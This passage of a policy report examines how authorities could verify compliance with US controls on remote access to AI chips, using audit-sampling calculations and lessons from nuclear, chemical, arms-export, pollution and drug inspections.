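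A provider could hide a customer's use by reporting the chips as idle. Suppose the log assigns 5.8 million chip-hours to customers and 0.3 million to repairs, and the provider says the other 1.1 million were idle. Those idle hours equal about 1,500 chips running all month, twice the threshold. The auditor could check the claim against the electricity meter, since idle chips use much less power than busy ones. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would give auditors independent figures for both.

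It is less clear which customers' chips the auditor should add together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one data centre, they exceed the threshold only when counted together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the threshold counts the access that covered companies receive at a site, which suggests a combined total. Katten, however, advises data centres to track each customer group separately. Until BIS settles the question, a cautious auditor would calculate both the combined total and a total for each group.

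### One customer at five providers

Suppose a Chinese developer wants 3,500 H100s and rents 700 from each of five unconnected cloud companies. Each company provides 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the total is 55.4 million, more than four times the threshold. If the developer could train efficiently across all five sites, it could finish the run in Shavit's example in about 82 days. Slow connections between the sites would make that difficult, but they would hardly matter for running finished models or doing many small experiments.

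Suppose an auditor picks one of the five providers at random and audits it perfectly. The auditor finds a Chinese customer with 700 chips, correctly logged and billed, and approves the provider. The auditor would approve the other four too, and would discover the total only by adding the five results.

The developer may not have broken the rule. If it runs one job across all five sites, BIS might argue that the sites are digitally linked. If it runs separate jobs, they probably are not, and perhaps none of the providers needs a licence. Even if the sites count as linked, each provider sees only its own share and may not know about the others. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method for adding up compute to be key issues for companies to raise in their comments on the rule, which are due by 19 January 2027.

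In practice, auditors would not know which providers the developer uses. The table assumes that auditors choose some of 50 providers at random and pool the results. They need to find the developer at two or more providers to see that its total exceeds the threshold.

| Providers audited | Finds the developer at least once | Finds it at two or more | Finds all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
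| 10 | 69% | 26% | about 0.01% |
| 25 | 97% | 83% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Auditors would have to visit 29 of the 50 providers for a 90% chance of finding the developer at two or more of them. Spreading the chips across more providers would not help the developer much against pooled audits. If it rented 70 chips from every provider, the combined records of any 11 would show that it was over the threshold.

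But all of these figures hold only if the developer uses the same name everywhere. If it rents through five shell companies, the auditors could visit every provider and still see five customers with 700 chips each.

### Periodic audits and continuous reporting

BIS could require every provider to report each month how many chips each customer used and who ultimately owns that customer, instead of sampling providers. BIS or an independent clearing house would add up the figures. Daily usage would be better than a monthly peak, because adding up peaks would double-count the chips of a customer who moved a job from one provider to another. The reports would have to cover small customers too, because if they covered only those with more than 100 chips, the developer could go unreported by renting 3,500 chips through 35 accounts of 100.

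Reporting need not cost much more than auditing, since providers already record usage to bill their customers. Both methods require checking who the customers are, which is the expensive part. If each auditor costs BIS $460,000 a year, an audit that takes two people two weeks costs about $35,000, and auditing all 50 providers once a year would cost $1.8 million. With reporting, BIS would still need some audits to check that the reports were true. If five of the 50 providers filed false reports, ten random audits a year would cost $350,000 and have a 69% chance of including at least one of them.

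Privacy is a stronger argument for periodic audits. An auditor can read the records at the provider's office and take away only the results, whereas monthly reports would give the US government a list of who rents AI chips worldwide and how many. Many customers would be European or Asian companies with no connection to China, and their own governments might forbid providers to send the data. An independent clearing house could reduce the problem by replacing company names with codes and telling BIS only about owners whose total exceeded the threshold.

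Neither method stops a customer from lying about who owns it. Monthly reports make the lie riskier, because analysts can look for accounts at different providers that opened in the same week or have the same payer. They can also question a shell company before it dissolves, while a yearly auditor may find only its log entries.

Ownership checks also miss a genuine Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese client, because the company is truthful about who owns it. To detect this, an auditor would have to read the company's contracts, trace its payments or use technical checks of what the chips compute.

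A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) already requires an independent laboratory to review every shipment of chips licensed for sale to China before export. But it leaves the buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access. BIS could require an independent auditor for that screening too, and for cloud companies elsewhere.

### Reactions and early enforcement

Supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called it "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

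Law firms that advise chip companies and data centres are more critical. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it restrict cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS can reply that it is regulating the transfer of chips, which the law already allows. That argument seems weaker when a data centre changes customers and the chips stay where they are.

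WilmerHale also calls the threshold "notably low". It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that each customer could have bought in a year without a licence under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. A higher threshold would spare some honest providers the paperwork, but it would let a customer who uses five providers rent more from each while staying below it.

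BIS now says that its October 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Whether or not BIS is right, this is the claim most likely to discourage cooperation, because a provider that opens its old customer records to an auditor may now be handing over evidence against itself.

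The Commerce Department may blacklist foreign companies that evade the rules or temporarily ban exports to them, and it will consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. But Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that it is unclear how BIS will judge licence applications, or what happens to a data centre that has applied but still has no licence when the 90 days end.

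By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, too short to judge how well BIS enforces it. BIS has so few officers abroad that it will probably rely heavily on exporters' records and voluntary disclosures. A supplier that wants to keep selling has good reason to demand customer records from a data centre, but much less reason to question records that look complete.

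## Lessons from nuclear, chemical and arms-export inspections

Nobody has yet inspected AI chips on a large scale, but inspectors have been checking nuclear material, chemical plants and exported weapons for decades. Nuclear inspectors try to detect the diversion of a set quantity of material within a set time, and use instruments where visits would be too slow or would have to be too frequent. Chemical inspectors visit a small share of plants, chosen partly at random. The United States checks a few suspicious commercial arms sales, but tries to count all the most sensitive weapons it transfers to other governments.

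### A quantity, a probability and a deadline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For each kind of material it sets a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It also sets a time limit for detecting the loss of that amount, based on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts.

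| Material | Significant quantity | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Separated plutonium could be made into a weapon within weeks, while low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment first. The IAEA can take more time in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material.

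The third number is the detection probability. IAEA planners have used 90% as a high level, 50% as a medium one and 20% as a low one. If a store holds S containers, and d of them would have to be empty for a significant quantity to be missing, the number to check is approximately:

n = S × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wants 8 kg has to empty four, so inspectors must check 438 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. If 10,000 chips are missing from a registry of 1 million, the same formula gives about 230 checks. Nuclear inspectors have to check 44% of the store and chip inspectors only 0.02% of the registry, because four containers are enough for a bomb, while a large AI cluster takes thousands of chips.

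A careful thief might instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 29 containers, but would have to measure the contents precisely enough to notice a 5% loss. The IAEA therefore combines quick radiation tests on many items, which expose empty or fake ones, with accurate measurements on a few. A chip inspector can similarly count racks or open some to look for missing trays.

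### Where seals and cameras replaced visits

Measuring 438 containers every month would require more than 5,000 measurements a year at one store. Inspectors can avoid most of them by sealing each container after the first measurement and measuring the contents again only if something is wrong with the seal.

Cameras do a similar job at spent-fuel ponds. The fuel assemblies are large, heavy and radioactive, so nobody can remove one without bulky equipment that a camera would record. Other instruments detect radiation as fuel leaves a reactor. The IAEA calls these instruments unattended because they work without an inspector present, and some send their data to the agency remotely.

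A fact sheet from the American Nuclear Society lists 24,800 installed seals, 1,563 cameras, 1,097 systems that measure nuclear material without damaging it, and 137 facilities that the IAEA monitored remotely. These figures appear to be from 2018, because the fact sheet's count of 3,011 field verifications matches the 2018 count in World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The IAEA reported that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

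Monitoring instruments have not replaced inspectors' visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or slightly more than two per location on average. By 30 June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to the IAEA (2025).

The IAEA regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field. They carry out 3,000 verifications a year, or about 11 per inspector, although several may work on the same one. The earlier estimates for chips assumed that an officer could make 45 visits a year. If treaty inspectors made 11, visiting 900 data centres a year would take about 82 people instead of 20. Nuclear inspections may take longer than chip checks, but the difference is a reason for a government to test the 45-visit assumption in a pilot before relying on it.

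### Why nuclear inspectors also visit at random

For separated plutonium, the one-month limit favours instruments or regular visits over random ones. Missing plutonium will still be missing at the next visit, so an inspector who comes on the first of every month will find any detectable loss within a month. Random visits averaging one a month would leave a 37% chance that no inspector came in the month after a loss.

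Plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium pose a different problem. The time limit is a year, but material is constantly arriving and leaving, so a yearly inventory would miss much of it. The IAEA can cover this flow with short-notice random inspections:

1. The operator regularly submits a list of what has arrived and what it is about to ship, before knowing whether an inspector will come. The list goes to a secure "mailbox" and the operator cannot change it afterwards.
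2. The operator keeps the listed items on site for an agreed period.
3. Inspectors arrive on a random day with little notice, read the list and measure a sample of the items.

A single visit can therefore expose any recent false declaration. This works because an operator who has declared an empty drum to be full of uranium cannot fill it in a couple of hours. It would work for chips too, if owners submitted a daily list of the serial numbers at each site. It would be less effective against a cloud company that lists a false customer, because the company might start a job that matches the list before the inspector reaches the machines.

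The IAEA also uses random visits to check how operators use their equipment. An enrichment plant permitted to make reactor fuel could rearrange its centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium. At some plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. They look for changes to the pipework and wipe surfaces with cloths, which a laboratory examines for particles of highly enriched uranium. These particles can remain long after the operator has restored the original pipework.

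This is similar to the problem of detecting a forbidden training run in a declared data centre, except that training leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample. The main lesson for chips is to choose the time limit for detection before the method. A limit of several months allows random visits, but a limit of a few weeks almost certainly requires monitoring instruments.

### Chemical plants chosen by lot

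The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some plants handle chemicals that the treaty lists by name. Many more make ordinary organic chemicals but might be able to switch to making weapons. These plants must be declared if, in the previous year, they made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in total, or more than 30 tonnes of any one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

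Roughly 4,000 of these plants are open to inspection. The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year, but for 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 a year, about 130 of them at these plants. At that rate, each plant would be inspected about once every 30 years on average.

An earlier method of selecting chemical plants for inspection picked a country first and then a plant within it. If every country had an equal chance, a plant in a country with five plants would be 200 times as likely to be inspected as one in a country with 1,000. The current method, described in slides by the OPCW, combines geographical balance with what the organisation knows about each plant. It divides plants that have never been inspected into three pools and puts previously inspected ones into a fourth, so that they may be selected again.

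OPCW member states have never settled on a permanent method for choosing which plants to inspect. The OPCW (2011) introduced the current method in January 2012 as an interim measure, and was still using it a decade later. The OPCW's (2023) review of the method's performance in 2022 judged it partly by how widely it spread inspections across countries. The method met the target of reaching at least half of the countries with plants open to inspection, but not the preferred level of 60%. Spreading visits this way helps reassure governments that nobody is singling them out, but it is not the best way to catch a violator if most of the risk is in a few countries.

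Suppose for simplicity that inspectors choose 130 of the 4,000 plants with equal probability and recognise every violation they see. If one plant is making weapons, they have a 3% chance of visiting it in a year and a 28% chance over ten years. If 40 plants are breaking the rules, the chance of visiting at least one in a year is 73%. If all 130 visits find no violations, the upper 95% confidence limit is still about 90 plants in violation. Clean inspections are therefore evidence against widespread cheating, but hardly any evidence against a single secret weapons plant.

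UK government guidance for companies (2016) describes more modest aims. Inspectors check that a plant's declaration is accurate, and the visits are meant to build confidence between states and deter violations. Those aims are reasonable for 130 visits. A chip agency that made only 50 random visits a year to 1,000 data centres could reasonably aim for about the same.

Visits also depend on inspectors being able to travel. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW completed only 55 of the 169 inspections budgeted for these plants, and in 2021 it completed 38 of 162 (OPCW, 2022). A plant's chance of a visit fell to about 1% a year. Remote instruments would have been less affected, at least until they needed repair.

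### Blue Lantern: checking a suspicious few

American companies need a licence from the State Department to sell weapons directly to foreign buyers. The department checks these sales, before or after shipment, through its Blue Lantern programme. Officials confirm that the buyer exists, the order is genuine and the goods are where they should be.

The programme is tiny compared with the trade. The State Department authorised $200.8 billion of such exports in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), and started 292 checks that year, or one for about every $690 million. In fiscal year 2025 it started more than 390 checks in 82 countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department keeps a watch list of about 295,000 names and reviewed 173,514 possible matches that year, more than 400 for every check.

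The department closed over 350 cases in 2025 and rated 27% unfavourable. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that someone refused to cooperate. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that a foreign company existed. As with BIS's checks, many of these unfavourable ratings show that officials could not verify a sale, not that anyone had diverted a weapon.

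The unfavourable rate fell from more than a third in 2024 to 27%, but this does not show that diversion became less common. Officials choose suspicious cases to check, so the rate depends partly on their targeting. The regional figures are even less reliable. The rate in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50%, but that region received only 4% of the new checks, or about 16. Blue Lantern helps stop doubtful sales before they happen, but it cannot measure diversion across the whole trade.

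### Golden Sentry: counting every serial number

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. Most items receive only routine monitoring, which can be very light. Officials abroad must make at least one routine check each quarter, which they do while carrying out other duties, according to GAO's *State Department Should Improve Investigations and Reporting of Foreign Partners’ End-Use Violations* (2025).

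Enhanced monitoring is much stricter and applies to 21 types of sensitive equipment, including Stinger missiles and some night vision devices. Officials normally have to record each item by serial number on delivery, then account for every item each year and inspect the security of storage sites. One official told GAO that he always checks the seals on missile containers and examines the missile for tampering if a seal is broken.

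The war in Ukraine showed how much monitoring exported weapons depends on access. The United States ordered most of its embassy staff out in February 2022 and reopened the embassy that August with fewer people, who could not travel to most areas outside Kyiv. That December, the Defense Department relaxed its rules for hostile areas. According to GAO's *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024), officials no longer had to check every serial number once a year, and trained Ukrainian personnel could report on the weapons instead, using video calls, text messages and barcode scanners.

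The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of closely monitored items overdue for an inventory fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, even though the items' total value grew from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion. It attributed the improvement to Ukrainian self-reporting and better American procedures.

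Self-reporting fills gaps in a database, but it does not provide an independent check. GAO criticised the Defense Department for not formally evaluating whether the relaxed system still worked. American officials could have tested it by choosing 230 items at random and independently accounting for each one. If they had found no unexplained losses, they could have been 90% confident that fewer than 1% of all the items were missing. Near the front, though, such checks might have been too dangerous.

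By June 2026 the Defense Department had found no credible evidence that anyone had illicitly diverted or misused American weapons in Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026). Diversion here excludes weapons that Russian forces captured in battle. The finding is encouraging because many people have been looking for such evidence, but a random sample with no cases of diversion or misuse would be stronger support.

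### When the records fall behind

Weapons that reached Ukraine through another country were harder to track. The inspector general found no inventory data for 30% of the closely monitored items that other governments had transferred. The State and Defense Departments had no agreement to notify officials in both countries of each approved transfer. A chip registry could develop the same gap whenever a reseller sells a server abroad, unless both the seller and the buyer have to report the sale.

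Records fell behind in Israel as well as Ukraine. In November 2024, the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza, Defense News (2025) reports. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Both governments are American partners with good reason to protect their supply of weapons. A chip registry, by contrast, would depend on thousands of companies, some of which would benefit from inaccurate records.

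If 12% of the entries in a registry of 20 million chips were overdue for confirmation, 2.4 million chips would need attention. That is 240 times the 10,000 missing chips that inspectors might be looking for. Automatic replies from the chips would clear most of these entries without a visit. Golden Sentry shows that complete coverage by hand takes constant work, so a government that wants complete coverage of chips should automate the routine part.

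Even a full count of equipment would not show how it is used. GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department's monitoring was not designed to detect governments using American weapons for unauthorised purposes. An official can confirm that all of a country's armoured vehicles are in their garage without learning where they went last month. Similarly, counting the chips in a declared data centre would not show what they are used for.

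Follow-up on possible violations was also poor. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations of all kinds. News reports and social media had revealed at least 12, and foreign governments had reported 15. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. In one closed case, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The department's tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated.

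### Where the comparison with chips fails

Nuclear inspectors can directly measure the material they want to control. They can tell how much plutonium is present from the radiation it emits, and a plant's inputs and outputs have to balance within measurement error. Compute accounting uses the same idea, but chip-hours are easier to falsify.

Chips are easier to verify than plutonium in one respect. One kilogram of plutonium can replace another, so a state might borrow some from a second plant to fill a gap before an inspection. The IAEA can guard against this by inspecting several plants at the same time. Attestation rules out this kind of borrowing with chips unless someone has stolen the keys.

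It makes sense to try to account for every Stinger missile, because one stolen missile could bring down an aircraft. A single stolen AI chip does little harm, and factories produce millions of new ones each year, so counting them all by hand would be wasteful. Sampling is a better fit, since even Baker's deliberately pessimistic treaty estimate came to only about four times the number of items the IAEA examines. Chips also become less important as better ones replace them, so an agency could eventually stop tracking old models, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years.

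The hardest difference to overcome is legal. Commercial ownership does not rule out inspections, since private companies own many of the plants that the OPCW inspects. But their governments have joined a treaty and passed laws that require the companies to admit inspectors, and the owners of AI chips have accepted no comparable obligation. The threat of losing future export licences gives a cloud company that wants more chips a reason to cooperate, but it has no hold over a smuggler who already has enough.

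Even a treaty does not guarantee access. In June 2026, the IAEA reported that it had stopped all field verification in Iran that February because of the military conflict (IAEA, 2026). It had just resumed with a routine inspection of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but had inspected no other declared nuclear facility in the country during the reporting period. A government that expelled chip inspectors could also disconnect any automatic monitors. Other countries would notice the lost connection at once but could not tell what the chips were doing.

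## Lessons from supply chains and pollution control

Nuclear, chemical and arms inspectors rarely learn how much cheating their visits prevent, because nobody measures the cheating independently. Economists have done so for village roads and factory pollution, by digging up the roads and measuring the pollution themselves. In these cases, and in drug regulation and fishing, checks worked best when the people being inspected could neither choose the inspector nor predict the check, and when a bad result had consequences for them.

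### Audits of village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. The projects cost about $8,900 on average and normally had a 4% chance of an audit by the national audit agency. Before building began, the research team told a random group of villages that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

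To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes at random points in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The team built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears without theft.

About 28% of spending was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that expected an audit. The size of the reduction is uncertain, since Olken's estimates range from five to nine percentage points and the smallest is not statistically significant.

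The threat of an audit seems to have been enough. Olken found no significant difference between villages that had already had a first audit during construction and those still waiting for one. This is encouraging for an agency with few inspectors, but these villages knew that auditors were coming. If BIS made 50 random visits a year to 1,000 sites, each site would have a 5% chance of a visit, close to the 4% chance of an audit under which 28% of the road money went missing. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance might achieve most of the benefit of guaranteed audits, but did not test this.

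Even when an audit was certain, a lot of money went missing, because audits seldom led to punishment. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and gave prosecutors little to use. Where the village head faced an election within two years, the audits reduced the share of money missing to about 6%, apparently because officials stole less when they could lose their jobs if exposed.

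The auditors' ratings of the paperwork were related to how much money was missing, but their ratings of the roads' physical condition had no detectable relationship to it. A road can look sound even if its layer of rock is too thin. Similarly, an inspector who only walks past racks of servers may learn less than one who reads the records and then tests a few machines.

The audits may also have encouraged nepotism. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others. Auditors did not check whom the project hired. Olken thinks officials may have replaced theft with favours to relatives, but the evidence is only suggestive. Strict counting of chips could likewise push some buyers towards renting chips abroad.

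Each audit cost $335, nearly 4% of the average project's cost, and reduced theft by about $468. By comparison, a $10,000 visit to a site with 10,000 chips worth $20,000 each would cost 0.005% of their value.

Olken also tried to get villagers to watch the officials by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Less wage money went missing, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that involving villagers reduced missing spending where no audit was coming, but not where villagers expected one. If people in the chip trade reacted the same way, inspections might reduce the number of tips from employees and competitors.

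### Auditors whom the factory pays

Private auditors could extend BIS's reach, but only if they report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Some factories could buy a report for $200 to $300. Even the average price was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

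Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in an experiment with 473 factories over two years. They made four changes for a random half of the factories:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees (about $900), while factories in the other half paid an average of 24,000.
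- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The problem was worse for particulates, or fine dust. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the work by Duflo and colleagues.

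The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour.

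The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. Without repeat visits, for example, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe.

India has since adopted part of this approach nationally. Its environmental audit rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They provide for auditors to be assigned at random and are meant to supplement official monitoring, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The Gujarat results do not show that random assignment would work without the other three changes.

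Pollution disperses, so a second reading ten days later cannot prove what the first auditor should have found. Comparing the two readings still works on average because a factory with poor equipment tends to keep polluting. A chip count is easier to recheck. If an auditor reports that a data centre is full and officials find it empty a week later, either the auditor was wrong or someone moved thousands of chips during that week.

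Suppose an auditor checks 45 chip sites and falsely approves five. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, BIS would recheck nine of the 45 at random and have a 69% chance of visiting at least one of the five. If the auditor falsely approved only one site, the chance of visiting it would be 20%.

### Monitors with a public timetable

Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor would come, but not when the second team would. At some American air monitoring sites, the whole timetable was public. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch by hand. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let some sites measure only one day in six, which cost about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000. It published the dates in advance because a random schedule would have been harder to run.

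*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate daily pollution around monitors that measured only one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Sites that measured every day had no such gap, and the gap disappeared where a monitor closed.

The average gap is small because most places had little reason to cheat most of the time. The gap was over 7% in counties where pollution had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, but Zou found no gap in counties well below the limit. A chip agency should likewise worry most about operators close to a legal threshold, even if average behaviour is good.

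Local governments were probably involved. They face costly restrictions if their air is too dirty, and they were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. Under an AI treaty, a host government that knew the inspection dates might similarly warn its data centres.

Zou found no significant gap at sites that measured one day in three, suggesting that doubling the frequency might solve the problem. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) estimates that from 2014 to 2020, pollution around these sites was about 9% higher when the monitors were off. The two analyses cover different years and measure pollution differently, so it is unclear whether cheating increased.

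The inspector general does not accuse any particular site of cheating. The EPA disputes the inspector general's findings but did not share the analyses behind its objection. It still agreed to stop publishing the schedule, and did so in December 2024. This makes it harder for factories to time their pollution, but the local agencies that run the monitors still have to know the dates.

Air pollution monitors that are supposed to run every day still have gaps. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that pollution was about 4% higher when these monitors were off. Local agencies generally have to report only 75% of scheduled measurements, so they could schedule maintenance for days when they expect dirty air. Nobody has shown that they do this deliberately, but the EPA could easily miss it. In one audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points. Over the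 three years an audit covers, the agency would report about 446,000 for fine particles alone.

The same allowance in a log of what chips compute could hide the entire 90-day training run in the earlier examples, since a quarter of a year is 91 days. An agency could accept short faults, but it should respond to a long gap with an immediate visit, and the operator should not be able to choose when gaps occur.

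An operator can also misuse continuous monitoring if it can see the readings. Texas gave one company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and keep the readings low. Oklahoma withdrew similar access after receiving such an allegation. If a data centre's staff could see the output of a power meter used to detect hidden training, they could similarly adjust how they disguised the training until it no longer triggered an alarm.

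Zou's method could be useful for chips because it compares behaviour on inspection days and other days. If inspectors had hourly electricity records, they could look for data centres whose power use changes whenever a visit is due. A single change might have an innocent cause, but the same change before several visits would be hard to explain.

### Automatic monitors in China

China's central government judges local officials partly on air quality, and those officials used to control much of the measurement. The central government then installed monitors that send it readings directly. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu studied this change at 654 monitoring stations, comparing readings just before and after each station was automated. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by about 35% and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no matching increase in pollution, so the earlier figures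 had probably been too low.

Automating China's air quality monitors did not end misreporting. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) compares local readings of fine particles in five Chinese cities with those from US diplomatic missions between 2015 and 2017. It concludes that some local governments were still misreporting, especially on days with high pollution. Officials can also tamper with the air that reaches a monitor. In 2016, officials in Xi'an blocked the intakes of automatic monitors with cotton, and a court later convicted them.

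The US embassy's air pollution monitors in China were useful because Chinese officials did not control them. An agency verifying AI chips also needs an independent source to check what chip owners report. For example, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software runs on the customer's own server, so inspectors should compare its reports with timing checks, electricity records and occasional physical counts of the chips.

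The government could also measure earlier cheating when it introduces location checks. Suppose inspectors visit 100 sites and find every chip they ask for, but 5% of the chips at those sites never respond once automatic checks begin. Some will be broken or disconnected, but the rest would show how much the inspectors had overlooked. BIS would learn more if it switched on the checks at randomly chosen sites first, before owners had time to correct their records.

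### Drug factories that know when inspectors are coming

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American drug factories without warning. For years it gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Much of the evidence in a drug factory, including laboratory records and stored samples, can last, but in 12 weeks staff can clean the building and rewrite or destroy records.

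In 2014 the FDA began a trial of short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. The journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections with the agency's worst rating rose by almost 60%. This comparison over time had no control group, so other changes could explain part of the increase. The FDA ended the trial in 2015. In May 2025 it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad.

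At the time, the FDA said it had found serious problems more than twice as often in foreign factories as in American ones, even though the foreign factories had been warned in advance. This doesn't show what the warning let factories hide, because the two groups may differ in quality. To find out, the FDA would have to choose at random which foreign factories get notice and compare the results.

The FDA can block imports from a factory that fails or refuses an inspection. This is a strong threat because a drug company has to keep shipping medicine to earn money. The threat of losing future export licences is weaker for an owner who already has enough chips.

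### Serial numbers on medicines

In 2013, Congress also required a tracking system for prescription medicines. Most packages must carry a unique serial number, and companies must exchange an electronic record each time they sell one to another company. Each company keeps its own records rather than sending them to a central database, and must respond when a regulator or trading partner investigates a suspicious package.

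The final stage was due in November 2023, but the FDA repeatedly gave companies more time. The last general exemption, for small pharmacies, was set to expire on 27 November 2026, more than 13 years after the law passed. The Chip Security Act covers far fewer manufacturers and products, but given this history, a one-year deadline looks ambitious if meeting it depends on records from thousands of resellers.

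Checking a package's serial number can reveal that the manufacturer never made it or that it was reported stolen, but not what is inside. Counterfeiters have sold genuine bottles of Gilead's HIV medicines with the wrong pills inside and false records of where the bottles came from. The alleged Super Micro replicas relied on the same weakness.

Copied serial numbers are easier to catch if everyone reports to a common system. Since 2019, European pharmacies have had to scan most prescription medicines when they dispense them, and the system marks each pack's number as used. Scanning a copy later triggers an alarm. A chip registry could similarly flag responses from two places under the same chip identity. It would not catch a smuggler who responds using the stolen key and keeps the chip itself from responding.

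### Filming every catch and checking a tenth

A fishery off British Columbia combines continuous recording with random inspection. Since 2006, boats that catch groundfish (species that live near the seabed, such as halibut and rockfish) with hooks or traps have had to account for all their fishing. Most do so with cameras, satellite positioning and winch sensors. The skipper records the catch from each haul, including fish thrown back, and an independent monitor counts what the boat brings ashore.

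After the trip, reviewers watch footage of a random sample of about 10% of the hauls and compare it with the logbook. If the two differ too much, the reviewers may watch all the footage at the owner's expense. Honest records therefore save the owner money, and the reviewers do not have to watch everything.

A fish thrown overboard is gone within seconds, but a reviewer can still see it on film weeks later. The skipper knows the camera is running but has to complete the logbook without knowing which hauls the reviewers will choose to check.

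Suppose a boat makes 30 hauls on a trip and reviewers watch three chosen at random. If the skipper falsifies one haul, the reviewers have a 10% chance of choosing it. If the skipper falsifies three, they have a 28% chance of choosing at least one, and over ten such trips the chance rises to about 96%. The method is therefore good at catching repeated cheating but will usually miss a single brief violation.

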